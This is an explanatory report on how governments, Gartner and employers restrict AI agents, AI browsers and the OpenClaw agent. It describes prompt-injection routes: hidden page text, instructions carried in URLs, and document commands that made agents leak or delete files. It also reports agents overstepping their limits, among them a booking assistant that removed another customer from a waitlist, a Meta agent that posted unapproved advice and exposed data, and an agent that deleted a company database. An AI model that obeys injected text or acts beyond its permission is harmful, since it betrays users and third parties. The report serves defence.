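In August, the Australian agency extended the restriction to individuals. ABC News had reported on 10 August that a person's AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day, advising individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also advised them to review and approve what an agent does, particularly when the agent deals with other companies' services or other users. The directorate didn't suggest that individuals could expand an agent's role later, so for them the restriction looks more like a standing limit. This is reasonable because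 few people can test an agent's security at home.

The directorate described the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The user wanted a place in a class, and the agent got one by breaking the gym's rules. The directorate didn't attribute the incident to prompt injection.

The restriction might not have prevented this, because most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk. At worst, they would expect a booking for the wrong day. They would be thinking of the risk to themselves, but another customer lost a place on the waiting list. Requiring approval for each change would have been more useful, as long as the assistant described the change accurately. A person would probably have refused to "remove another customer from the waiting list", but would have approved the same change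 if the assistant had described it only as "book Tuesday's class".

The gym could also have prevented the harm by not letting one customer's account change another's place. The directorate therefore advised organisations that develop websites and online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. A secure booking system protects customers even from agents whose owners don't follow the advice to restrict them.

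The Australian Signals Directorate later released guidance on harnesses, the software that runs an agent's model and connects it to tools, and announced it in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

### Governments' own use of agents

Canada has given both versions of the advice. One of its agencies co-wrote the guide that advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. For the government's own departments, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends exploring "low-risk internal workflows before higher-impact use cases". It lists procurement, grants and decisions that affect people's rights or finances as high-impact contexts. It doesn't forbid agents there, but says public servants should make the final decisions and authorise any consequential action.

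The Canadian guide also has a more useful test of low risk than any in the joint guidance. When an agent's action changes something, such as by sending a message, spending money or updating a record, a person should confirm it "unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". Moving an invoice to the wrong folder meets both conditions. A £5 payment has little impact, but the company can't easily take it back, so a clerk should confirm it.

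The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to skip the confirmation. But a use that fails the test needs only a person's approval, so this is a mitigation rather than a restriction on use. The Government of Canada comes closer to restricting use by recommending legal reviews to identify where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody could fully undo its actions.

One of its case studies shows why even an agent that only drafts text needs checking. The agent drafts replies to people who contact a government service. During a busy period, it starts causing cases to close, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. Some people receive incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases. To prevent this, the department removes the agent's ability to change a case's status and has software pause the agent if it tries.

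Confirmation takes staff time, which governments may not have. MeriTalk (2026) reported that two US officials disagreed at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 about whether agencies could always keep a person involved. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security team at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could manage this at every step as their use of AI grew, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

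Both positions could be right for different tasks. An agent that sorts documents can report afterwards, as Rojas proposed, because anyone can move the documents back. If an agent approves a grant, reports and monitoring may come too late because the agency would already have paid. The Canadian guide addresses the staffing problem more directly by telling departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, how to pay for it, and what to do when reviewers tire of approving things. A department that can't afford the reviewers could then leave the agent out of that task.

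The officials' views on access were closer to the joint guide's. Rojas said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, because current models weren't mature enough without a good risk management framework and network protections. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal called prompt injection a realistic threat to agencies and recommended controls outside the model, including a way for staff to stop an agent. His company sells security products, but his advice is the same as the agencies'.

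It is harder to find out which tasks governments give to agents. The Center for Internet Security cites a survey of state technology officers, but the survey's figures on daily use cover generative AI in general, including chatbots that only produce text. A state whose employees use generative AI every day may therefore have no agents.

Leaders are also pressing their own governments to adopt AI. The White House memorandum that defines high-impact AI for US agencies is part of an effort to speed up federal use of AI. When CISA released the joint guide, acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was "committed to supporting the US's adoption of AI", according to HSToday. Canada's guide for departments lists "underuse" alongside misuse as something to avoid.

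This pressure makes the advice to restrict agents' tasks harder to follow than the advice to restrict their access. An official can limit an agent's permissions and still report that the department has adopted AI, but keeping agents out of procurement means giving up a project. In MeriTalk's account of the October conference, the speakers discussed permissions, monitoring and human oversight, but none proposed limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

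## Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Gartner's advice covers only AI browsers, whereas the Five Eyes agencies' advice covers every kind of AI agent. On 1 December 2025 Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, by the analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. They wrote that heads of information security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future to minimize risk exposure" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). This is much firmer than the NCSC's wording, "may not be a good use case".

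### The block and its exceptions

The analysts define an AI browser by two features, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. One is a sidebar that summarises, searches or translates web pages using the developer's AI services. The other is an "agentic transaction capability", which lets the browser navigate websites and complete tasks on them, especially where the user is logged in. Their examples are OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet.

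Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news report on the advice, pointed out that Microsoft Edge already fit the definition too. Edge comes free with Windows, and Google was adding agent features to Chrome, the most popular browser. A company that took "all AI browsers" literally would have had to block or modify software that came with its computers.

Xu probably didn't mean that. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, he wrote that if Edge gained more agentic functions, it would be "an attractive option" for companies that already keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. He summarised the advice as "block for now, then pilot only when the technology becomes more secure and reliable".

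He also gave instructions for companies that are considering an AI browser or already testing one:

- Review the security of the vendor's cloud service, and stop staff from installing the browser if the service fails the review.
- Choose pilot users who understand AI well, and give them only low-risk tasks without sensitive data or critical applications.
- Tell them to watch the agent and stop it if it does anything unexpected.
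- Turn off data retention and regularly delete stored histories.
- Decide deliberately whether the browser may connect to company email.

According to Arnott's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*, the report includes mitigations for organisations with a higher tolerance for risk. The analysts expect a longer block for organisations with a low tolerance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes their reason: "erroneous actions by AI agents will remain a concern".

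Some practitioners doubted that companies could do the security review. Will Tran of the software security company Spin.AI said in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* that vendors won't let customers audit a model's training data or how it processes prompts. A company can still find out from a review where the vendor stores data and for how long, but not whether the model will ignore a hidden instruction, which even the vendor doesn't know.

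### Which risks come from prompt injection

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) quotes the analysts as calling indirect prompt injection "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers". But most of the risks that they and Xu list don't depend on it. The table gives an example of each risk at the building company, assuming its accounts clerk uses an AI browser.

| Risk | Example | Would a perfect defence against prompt injection remove it? |
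|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a thief | Yes |
| Stolen passwords | The agent enters the clerk's password on a fake bank site | Partly, because a convincing fake could also fool the agent without hidden text |
| Data sent to the vendor | The sidebar sends an open payroll page to the vendor's servers | No |
| Mistakes | The agent orders 400 doors instead of 40 | No |
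| Skipped training | The clerk tells the agent to complete the annual security course | No |
| Ordinary software flaws | A bug lets a stranger into the clerk's browser account | No |

The data risk is the one staff are most likely to meet in their daily work. A clerk might ask the sidebar to summarise a supplier's catalogue while the payroll is open in another tab, and the browser might send both to its vendor. This can happen without any attack, and the analysts call the resulting loss "irreversible and untraceable".

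A defence against prompt injection would therefore not be enough to satisfy Gartner. Conversely, a company can deal with the data risk and remain just as exposed to prompt injection, which is the weakness in Xu's exception for Edge. A company that already trusts Microsoft with its files loses little by letting Microsoft's browser read them, but that trust doesn't help the browser's agent recognise a hidden instruction. The EchoLeak flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is part of the same trusted service.

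Xu's article doesn't mention prompt injection by name. He warns that attackers can deceive AI browsers into visiting phishing sites, and otherwise writes mostly about data, mistakes and default settings. A security officer who read only the article might approve Edge without considering prompt injection, the threat that the original report put first.

### Reading strangers' pages while logged in

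Suppose the building company's clerk opens the bank's site, the email inbox and the order system in a browser every morning. After the clerk logs in, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so the clerk doesn't have to log in again. If an agent in that browser clicks "pay", the browser sends the same cookie.

An ordinary browser stops one website from reading another, so a malicious page can't read the bank statement open in the next tab. An AI browser's agent can read both, because much of its usefulness comes from working across sites. Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, told TechNewsWorld that an AI browser "understands all the tabs that are open".

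An attacker could therefore use hidden text on the tile supplier's page to tell the agent to copy the bank statement into the supplier's enquiry form. The attacker wouldn't need a password or a flaw in the bank's website. Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described the same problem with AI browsers with access to Gmail or Google Drive. "The agent already has the keys," he said in ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*.

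Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that hidden commands on a page could make Comet expose a user's emails when the user only wanted a summary, according to Fortune (2025). *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025), by the data security company Cyberhaven, describes a page the company built that told ChatGPT to go to Facebook. When the testers asked Atlas what was on their page, it described Facebook. This did no harm, but the browser had followed the page's instructions instead of the user's.

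The security firm Cato Networks showed that an attacker can put instructions in the web address of a legitimate site, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A link to a real supplier could then carry an attack through no fault of the supplier, so a company can't solve prompt injection by keeping a list of dangerous sites.

Like the accounts assistant, the AI browser has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. But somebody at the company chose the assistant's permissions and could list them on one page, whereas the browser agent can access whatever the clerk is logged in to that day. If the clerk logs in to the tax office's website, the agent gets access to the company's tax records without anyone having reviewed that access.

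Logging out of every account would help, since the agent could then do little more than a stranger could. David C's privilege rule would require something like this once the agent has read a stranger's page. But a browser that can't use the clerk's accounts can't do most of the work the clerk wanted it for.

### How a company blocks an AI browser

A company has three main ways to block an AI browser.

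Application control is software on company computers that decides which programs may run. The IT department can block Comet by name, or it can allow only approved programs, which also blocks browsers it doesn't yet know about. Application control suited the market in December 2025, when Arnott, of the data security company Forcepoint, wrote that there were "only a handful of AI browsers".

An IT department can use network rules to stop company computers from reaching the browser's download page and the servers that run its model. If someone installs the browser anyway, its AI features won't work on those computers. But a company that pays for ChatGPT may not be able to block OpenAI's servers without losing ChatGPT too.

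Managed browser policies are settings that the IT department applies to every copy of a browser. They can forbid extensions or turn features off, so staff can keep using Chrome without its agent. However, the vendor has to provide a suitable switch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* described a switch that let administrators turn off the agent in Atlas, but the same switch also turned it off in ChatGPT.

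The table shows how each method deals with the different places where a browser agent can run.

| Where the agent runs | Application control | Network rules | Managed browser policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI browser | Blocks it | Block its AI features on the company's network | Little use, since they apply to other browsers |
| Extension in Chrome | Misses it, because Chrome is an approved program | Work if the company can do without the vendor's servers | Block it |
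| Feature built into Edge or Chrome | Works only by blocking the whole browser | Work only if the feature uses separate servers | Turn it off if the vendor provides a switch |
| Browser on the vendor's own servers | Misses it | Work if the company can do without the vendor's service | Miss it |
| Employee's own laptop at home | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it |

The lower rows became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas on 9 August, less than a year after launching it. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the ChatGPT desktop app would get its own browser, which could log into accounts and download files. OpenAI also introduced a cloud browser, in which agents work on OpenAI's servers. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, an extension would also bring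 ChatGPT into Chrome. James Sun of OpenAI explained that getting people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the one they already used.

If a company had forbidden Atlas but approved the ChatGPT app, the update could have given its staff a browser agent again without anyone changing a rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* advised administrators to help people move to "an approved, supported browser", which assumes that someone has checked what the approved browser now does. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* gave the better advice to do a new security review and limit the agent to the accounts and pages each task requires.

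A rule about what agents may do would stay useful longer than a list of products. The building company could forbid any agent to act on a website where an employee is logged in to a work account. No single setting enforces this rule everywhere, but the IT department can check every new app, extension and update against it.

The company can also protect the accounts. reddogsecurity's *Why CISOs Should Block AI Browsers Now (And What That Actually Means)* recommends step-up authentication for sensitive applications, which requires further proof of identity before an important action. If the bank required a code from the clerk's phone for every new payee, an agent in any browser would have to stop there. This isn't complete protection either. Fortune described a demonstration in which Atlas's agent clicked a button that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard. A user who later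 pasted the link could reach a phishing site and give away both password and code.

A company can go further by requiring staff to use a secure enterprise browser, which it controls centrally, for work applications. That would stop Comet on a clerk's own laptop from reaching the order system. Gartner (2025) predicted that 25% of organisations would use such browsers by 2028. According to Palo Alto Networks, which sells one, Gartner put the share at about 10% in February 2026. Most companies therefore could not rely on this method yet, but they could add Atlas to a list of forbidden programs in an afternoon.

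### OpenAI's own restriction

Before it retired Atlas, OpenAI advised business customers against some of the same uses as Gartner. In the FAQ of its guide for them, it wrote: "Do not use Atlas with regulated, confidential, or production data." Regulated data included health records and payment card details. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI only recommended "caution" with such data.

The firmer version excludes most office work. The building company's invoices and bank statements are confidential, and its order system holds production data, the live data a business runs on. The clerk could have used Atlas to compare the prices of tiles, but not to pay for them. OpenAI suggested a pilot with a small group of users, non-sensitive test data and no passwords to live systems.

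Its reasons were mostly missing controls. Atlas was in beta, and OpenAI's security certifications didn't cover it. Atlas didn't send activity records to the systems companies use for monitoring and legal investigations. It had no lists of allowed or forbidden sites, and customers couldn't choose the region where OpenAI stored their data. Customers that needed any of the missing items should treat Atlas as "out of scope for now".

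A vendor can add all of these without making prompt injection less likely to succeed. Records of the agent's actions would help the building company find out how a thief got the money, but they wouldn't stop the payment.

Atlas's default settings were less strict than Gartner's advice. On OpenAI's Enterprise plan, Atlas was off until an administrator enabled it, but on the Business plan it was on without an administrator's approval. Employees of a company on the Business plan could therefore have used Atlas for confidential work before anyone in charge had read Gartner's warning.

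### What the download figures show

It isn't clear how many organisations followed Gartner's advice or how many ran pilots instead. Some only passed the warning on. *Gartner* (2025), a notice on a University of Hong Kong data protection site, repeated the headline that organisations should block all AI browsers, then described the advice as being to assess risks and set strict policies.

Cyberhaven tracked downloads of Atlas on its customers' computers from 21 to 27 October 2025, the week of the launch. At 27.7% of companies, at least one employee had downloaded it, and at some companies up to 10% of the workforce had. Atlas ran only on Macs, and employees had downloaded it on 1.7% of Macs across all companies.

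A few curious people are enough to produce the first number, though it sounds more alarming than the last. If each Mac has a 1.7% chance of a download, a company with only 19 Macs has about a 28% chance of at least one (1 − 0.983¹⁹), and a company with 200 Macs has about a 97% chance. A count of companies with at least one download mainly shows that somebody in a large organisation will try a famous new product.

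Some of Cyberhaven's other figures need care:

- It says that 67% of "users in the technology sector" downloaded Atlas, along with 50% in pharmaceuticals and 40% in finance. That can't be right if only 1.7% of Macs had it. The percentages probably refer to companies with at least one download.
- The headline of its press release gives the share of companies as 24%, while the text gives 27.7%.
- It reports 62 times as many downloads of Atlas as of Comet. This appears to compare each browser's launch week. In the week Atlas came out, its own figures suggest a ratio of about ten to one.

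The company sells software that tracks data in Atlas, and the article ends by inviting readers to buy it, so the company has a reason to make the numbers sound large. It doesn't state how many companies or computers it counted. Download numbers also don't show how many people use the browser for work.

The figures aren't evidence that employees defied a ban, because Gartner didn't recommend one until five weeks later. They do show that a company has little time to decide, and that if it waits for an analyst's report, it will have to ask people to remove software they have already installed. According to Cyberhaven's chart, downloads were highest on the first day, at 7 per 1,000 Macs, and had fallen to 1.3 by the seventh.

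### Whether a ban can work

Security Boulevard published the most detailed criticism, arguing that Gartner's advice treats a symptom and leaves the larger problem in place. Employees already paste confidential documents into chatbots, and they can still do so if a company blocks the AI browser's sidebar. Security Boulevard also argues that prompt injection threatens every AI agent, and that companies can ban Comet and Atlas but not Microsoft, because agents are now part of office software, messaging and video calls.

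This is partly right, since EchoLeak needed no AI browser and the ChatGPT app got a browser after Atlas disappeared. The comparison with pasting works for data but not for actions. A chatbot that receives a pasted bank statement can leak it, but can't make a payment unless someone has also given it access to the account. An AI browser has that access whenever the clerk is logged in to the bank.

The spread of agents through office software is also a poor reason to allow them in browsers. If Slack and Microsoft 365 expose a company to the same attack, the company has a reason to look for ways to turn agents off in those products too. Security Boulevard instead recommends buying AI security tools and names six, but it cites no evidence that they stop prompt injection. It also gives no source for its claim that 60% of large enterprises use autonomous agents.

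Critics also object that bans push employees into secrecy. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and preferred to assess each AI service. Mark St. John of Neon Cyber said in IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* that the friction from blocking makes people look for alternatives on their own.

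In May 2026, his company, Neon Cyber, surveyed 227 American office workers who used AI in their jobs, and 48.3% admitted knowingly breaking an AI policy. The survey covered AI tools in general. IT Brew doesn't report any comparison of employers that block tools with those that don't, so the result can't show that blocking makes people break the rules. Neon Cyber also sells browser security, which employers would need less if they blocked everything.

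Some employees would get around a block. Randolph Barr, head of information security at Cequence Security, told Alger that people try AI browsers at home first and bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser sync, which copies settings and data between computers. He still thought companies had good reason to be cautious.

An imperfect ban can still reduce the risk. If 300 of a firm's employees would use an approved AI browser, but only 30 would use one secretly under a ban, the ban cuts the number of people exposed by 90%. It would increase the total risk only if the average secret user posed more than ten times the risk of an approved one.

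That could happen with data. An approved user may have a contract that stops the vendor from training on the company's documents, while a secret user may have a free account with the default settings. It is less likely with prompt injection, because both users' agents read the same web pages and can be fooled by the same text. Approval would allow monitoring and limits on which sites the agent can visit, but it would not provide a reliable defence. The argument about secrecy is therefore much stronger against banning sidebars than against banning agents that act in logged-in accounts.

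A company could use that difference by offering staff an approved sidebar under a business contract and blocking agents from acting in work accounts. The sidebar would remove the most common reason to install something secretly. The clerk could still get a summary of the tile catalogue, though a hidden instruction in the catalogue might make the summary wrong. The company would also have to close the image route that EchoLeak used.

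### Gartner's position in 2026

Gartner doesn't appear to have revised the advice in public. *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), a Japanese translation published on 20 February, repeats it in full. A note in the translation dates Xu's original article to January 2026. Most of Gartner's research is available only to paying clients, so they may have access to a newer version.

By September, Gartner was describing the problem more broadly. In the notice for a conference session, *Expose and Tame AIs Top 3 Blind Spots*, it told security leaders to "discover and manage" AI browsing, AI built into other products, and AI that staff use without permission. The notice didn't mention blocking. It is only a few lines advertising a half-hour talk, so it is weak evidence that Gartner changed its mind, but managing AI browsing is more realistic than blocking it once the agent is part of Chrome.

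Xu wanted to keep the block until the tools had matured and vendors had proven "robust safeguards", but gave no test for either. Thurrott reported that Gartner expected just understanding the risks to take "years, not months".

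## OpenClaw, unsanctioned use and the pressure to adopt agents

In November 2025, a month before Gartner told companies to block AI browsers, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released an AI agent that could operate a whole computer. He called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised a trademark complaint, and then renamed it OpenClaw. Its code is open-source, so anyone can download and change it. By March 2026, 60-year-olds in Shanghai were lining up at events where technicians installed it for them, according to The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw*. That month, Chinese state employers were telling their staff not to install it.

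OpenClaw is a good test of use restrictions because people wanted it so much. Employers that forbade it had to deal with unsanctioned use, meaning employees using AI tools their organisation has forbidden or not approved.

### What OpenClaw could read and do

OpenClaw connects a language model to the user's own computer. It reads the screen, opens files, browses the web and runs scripts, all with the permissions of the user's account, according to ZDNet Korea's *'제2의 자비스' 물거품…네카당이 금지한 오픈클로, 어떻길래*. The Korean journalist 이 explained in *나 대신 PC 조작하는 AI '오픈클로'…IT업계 사용금지령* that it can also move the mouse and type. Users can tell it through WhatsApp or Slack to clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight.

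Suppose the building company's clerk installs OpenClaw on the office computer. It can open the payroll file, because the clerk can. It reads the timber yard's email, which anyone could have written. It can send messages, and if the clerk has logged in to the bank, it can make payments. That gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta and all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and few people who install it would then remove one of the three. As with an AI browser, nobody at the company has chosen these permissions. OpenClaw's permissions extend beyond the browser to every file and program the clerk can open.

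ZDNet Korea reported that Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, published a demonstration in which malicious commands in a document made OpenClaw steal or delete files. Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons from an online marketplace where the security company Snyk found many cases of exposed login credentials.

Some of the danger was unrelated to prompt injection. OpenClaw agents had their own social network, Moltbook, and the security firm Wiz found signs of a large data leak in its account records. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 맘대로 PC 조작… 네이버 등 ‘오픈클로’ 금지령* (2026), the leak included 1.5 million API keys and more than 4,000 private messages. A thief with a working API key can use software to get into a user's account without having to fool a model.

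Users liked OpenClaw for its lack of restrictions, which was also why security staff feared it. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of Zafran Security told Fortune (2026). A safer version with fewer permissions would be less useful, so an employer can't expect people to give up the dangerous permissions willingly.

### Who restricted it

The best-documented company bans are South Korean. In February 2026, Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices. Financial News (2026) published a statement from a Kakao representative confirming the restriction notice. The Korean press reported similar restrictions at the search company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Karrot.

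The Chinese restrictions affected far more people, but the details come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported in March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned it outright and others required prior approval, according to the Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

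| Organisation | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Not on the internal network or work devices | Company statement |
| Naver and Karrot | Internal bans or blocks | Several Korean news reports |
| Chinese agencies, state companies and banks | Warnings, some bans and some requirements for approval | Unnamed people familiar with the notices |
| Meta | Company ban | Second-hand reports |

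The evidence that Meta banned OpenClaw is the weakest in the table. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) names Meta among the companies that banned the tool, but an AI system wrote that summary. The security company Adversa AI also lists Meta, and adds Google. Meta may well have banned OpenClaw, but these reports are weak evidence of how it did so.

Microsoft seems to have warned its employees instead. Staff in an AI safety unit sent everyone a security review stating that OpenClaw was not a "solved version of computer use", according to an internal memo described by Digital Today. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had meanwhile shown interest in the tool.

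Chinese employers enforced their notices partly by telling some staff who had already installed OpenClaw to notify their superiors, who would arrange a security check and possibly remove the software. Some employees of state banks and agencies couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

Kakao's rule covers the company's devices and network but not employees' home computers, which are much harder to inspect than office ones. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, and many enthusiasts bought a separate small computer for it, usually Apple's Mac mini. If such an agent can log in to its owner's work email, an attacker can reach the company's data without touching a company device. An employer can prevent this by allowing only devices it manages to log in to work accounts.

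For everyone else in China, the government mostly recommended mitigations. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the industry ministry told users through its vulnerability database to run the latest official version, grant minimum permissions and limit the agent's exposure to the internet. It also told them not to set up OpenClaw with an administrator account or turn off its logs. The building company's clerk could follow all these instructions and still have an agent that reads the timber yard's email and can pay invoices.

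### What happened to its use

OpenClaw kept spreading after the bans. According to Bizhankook, Steinberger said it attracted two million visitors within a week of its release. In February, Korean buyers had to wait over a month for a Mac mini from Apple. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* described use as still growing despite the warnings. In mid-April, weeks after the Chinese notices, China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) advised businesses on what the surge meant for them.

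The public figures show only that bans at some employers didn't deter everyone else, not that the bans failed. A visitor to a website may never install anything, and a student who runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home isn't breaking Kakao's rules. Judging the bans would require knowing how many employees of Kakao or a Chinese bank used OpenClaw before and after the notices.

Other parts of the Chinese state were encouraging people to build on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond very fast to new technology, but that people were adopting these agents even faster.

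### Why people and companies want agents

Employees mainly want to save time. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 80% of respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity. About 72% of those who answered that question were executives or senior managers, but junior staff gave similar answers. These are people's own estimates, and a person can feel faster without getting more done. For unsanctioned use, the feeling matters more than the actual gain, because someone who believes an agent saves an hour a day has a reason to keep using it even if the finance director is unconvinced.

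Employers sometimes add to this pressure by making AI use a factor in how they manage employees' performance. McKinsey's survey found this was more common at the companies of "high performers", its term for the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant. If the building company judged its clerk on AI use while banning the most capable agent, the clerk would have a motive to break the ban and a good excuse afterwards. The survey doesn't show how often this happens.

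Companies fear falling behind. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents (using them beyond pilots) in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

Investors have shown managers that they reward companies for offering agents and dislike restrictions on them. The Straits Times reported that enthusiasm for OpenClaw helped push shares in MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer with its own version, up nearly 640% from their listing price. When news of the official notices broke, Tencent's shares lost most of that day's gains and MiniMax's also fell.

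Vendors also have a reason to want agents to do more by themselves. Developers usually pay for a language model by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot because it works in steps, and the model rereads the growing prompt at each one. If a task starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model will have read 495,000 tokens by the end of the 30th step, almost 250 times as many as it would read to give one answer. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, and a customer on a flat fee may pay nothing extra. But a vendor that charges by the token generally earns more from an agent that keeps working than from one that stops after each step to wait for a person.

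McKinsey's Michael Chui made a similar point about customers' costs. The price of a token has fallen, he wrote, but the number of tokens people use has risen even faster. About one in five respondents said that the cost of running AI had limited their organisation's use of it. So companies do restrict agents when the bill is large enough, though they can ignore the risk of theft more easily than a monthly bill.

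### Unknown agents and reported incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security standards for online services, ran the most useful survey of agents that employers don't know about. Of the 418 IT and security professionals who responded in January 2026, 82% had discovered previously unknown AI agents in their organisation during the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling such agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

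An agent the security team doesn't know about isn't necessarily forbidden, since a manager may have approved it without telling them. It may also be left over from a finished project, as only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Neon Cyber's survey is better evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, because almost half of the office workers in it admitted breaking an AI policy.

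Respondents found unknown agents in places that make a list of banned programs hard to rely on. The most common were internal automation systems (51%) and language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent found them in online business software with built-in automation.

The survey is also the source of the often-repeated figure that 65% of organisations had an incident related to AI agents within a year. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes these organisations as having had at least one security incident involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow". An autonomous workflow could be ordinary automation with no language model. The alliance's announcement lists the consequences of these incidents but not their causes, so the 65% can't be used as a measure of prompt injection attacks.

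Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that the most common consequence of these incidents was data exposure (61%), followed by disruption to operations (43%), unintended actions in business processes (41%), financial losses (35%) and delays to services (31%). These percentages probably refer only to organisations that had an incident. If so, about 23% of all respondents (35% of the 65% that had an incident) reported losing money.

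No respondent with an incident reported that it had no material impact, which is surprising because most security teams deal with plenty of trivial incidents. Perhaps respondents counted only the incidents they remembered as serious, or the question encouraged them to name some harm.

A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), was published five days earlier and found a much lower figure, with 47% reporting a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Zenity paid for this survey, which had 445 respondents according to the website Claw Times. Chance alone would very rarely produce an 18-point gap between two random samples of this size, so the respondents or the questions must have differed. A reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Both sponsors sell protection for agents, so neither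 had much reason to prefer a narrow definition of an incident.

The first survey also gives some idea of how many organisations follow advice like that of the Five Eyes agencies. About 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. But when an agent exceeds its permitted scope, only 11% block the action automatically. Another 38% ask a person to approve it, and 24% require a log entry.

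### Damage without an attacker

In OpenClaw's best-known mishap, a software engineer gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and it sent about 500 unwanted messages to people in his contacts, Bloomberg reported. This required no malicious text. The engineer had given OpenClaw permission to send messages for a useful purpose, and nothing limited the number.

Meta had a more serious incident in March 2026 with an agent of its own that resembled OpenClaw. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describe what happened:

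1. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A second employee used the agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the second employee's approval.
4. The first employee followed its advice.
5. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data that they had no authority to see.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed it but said that "no user data was mishandled", and there was reportedly no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. According to an employee, other security problems also contributed to the severity.

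The agent gave wrong advice using a permission that seems about as harmless as any, posting on an internal forum. A person with more power acted on the advice and opened the data, much as the operator at the waterworks might act on a false ranking of alarms. Meta's own Rule of Two would probably have let the agent run unsupervised, since it was reading a colleague's question rather than a stranger's. Requiring approval before each post could have let the second employee stop it, but only if that employee knew enough to see that the answer was wrong.

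An AI agent also deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, without any attacker telling it to. Filtering out malicious instructions doesn't help in a case like this because there are none. As at Replit, the risk depends on whether the agent's credentials allow it to delete live records.

An agent that reads nothing from outside therefore still needs limits on its permissions. It should not be able to delete the only copy of anything, and its credentials should not give access to the backups. These limits protect the company from both thieves and the agent's own mistakes, so the company doesn't have to know which is more likely.

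### Whether restriction costs more than it saves

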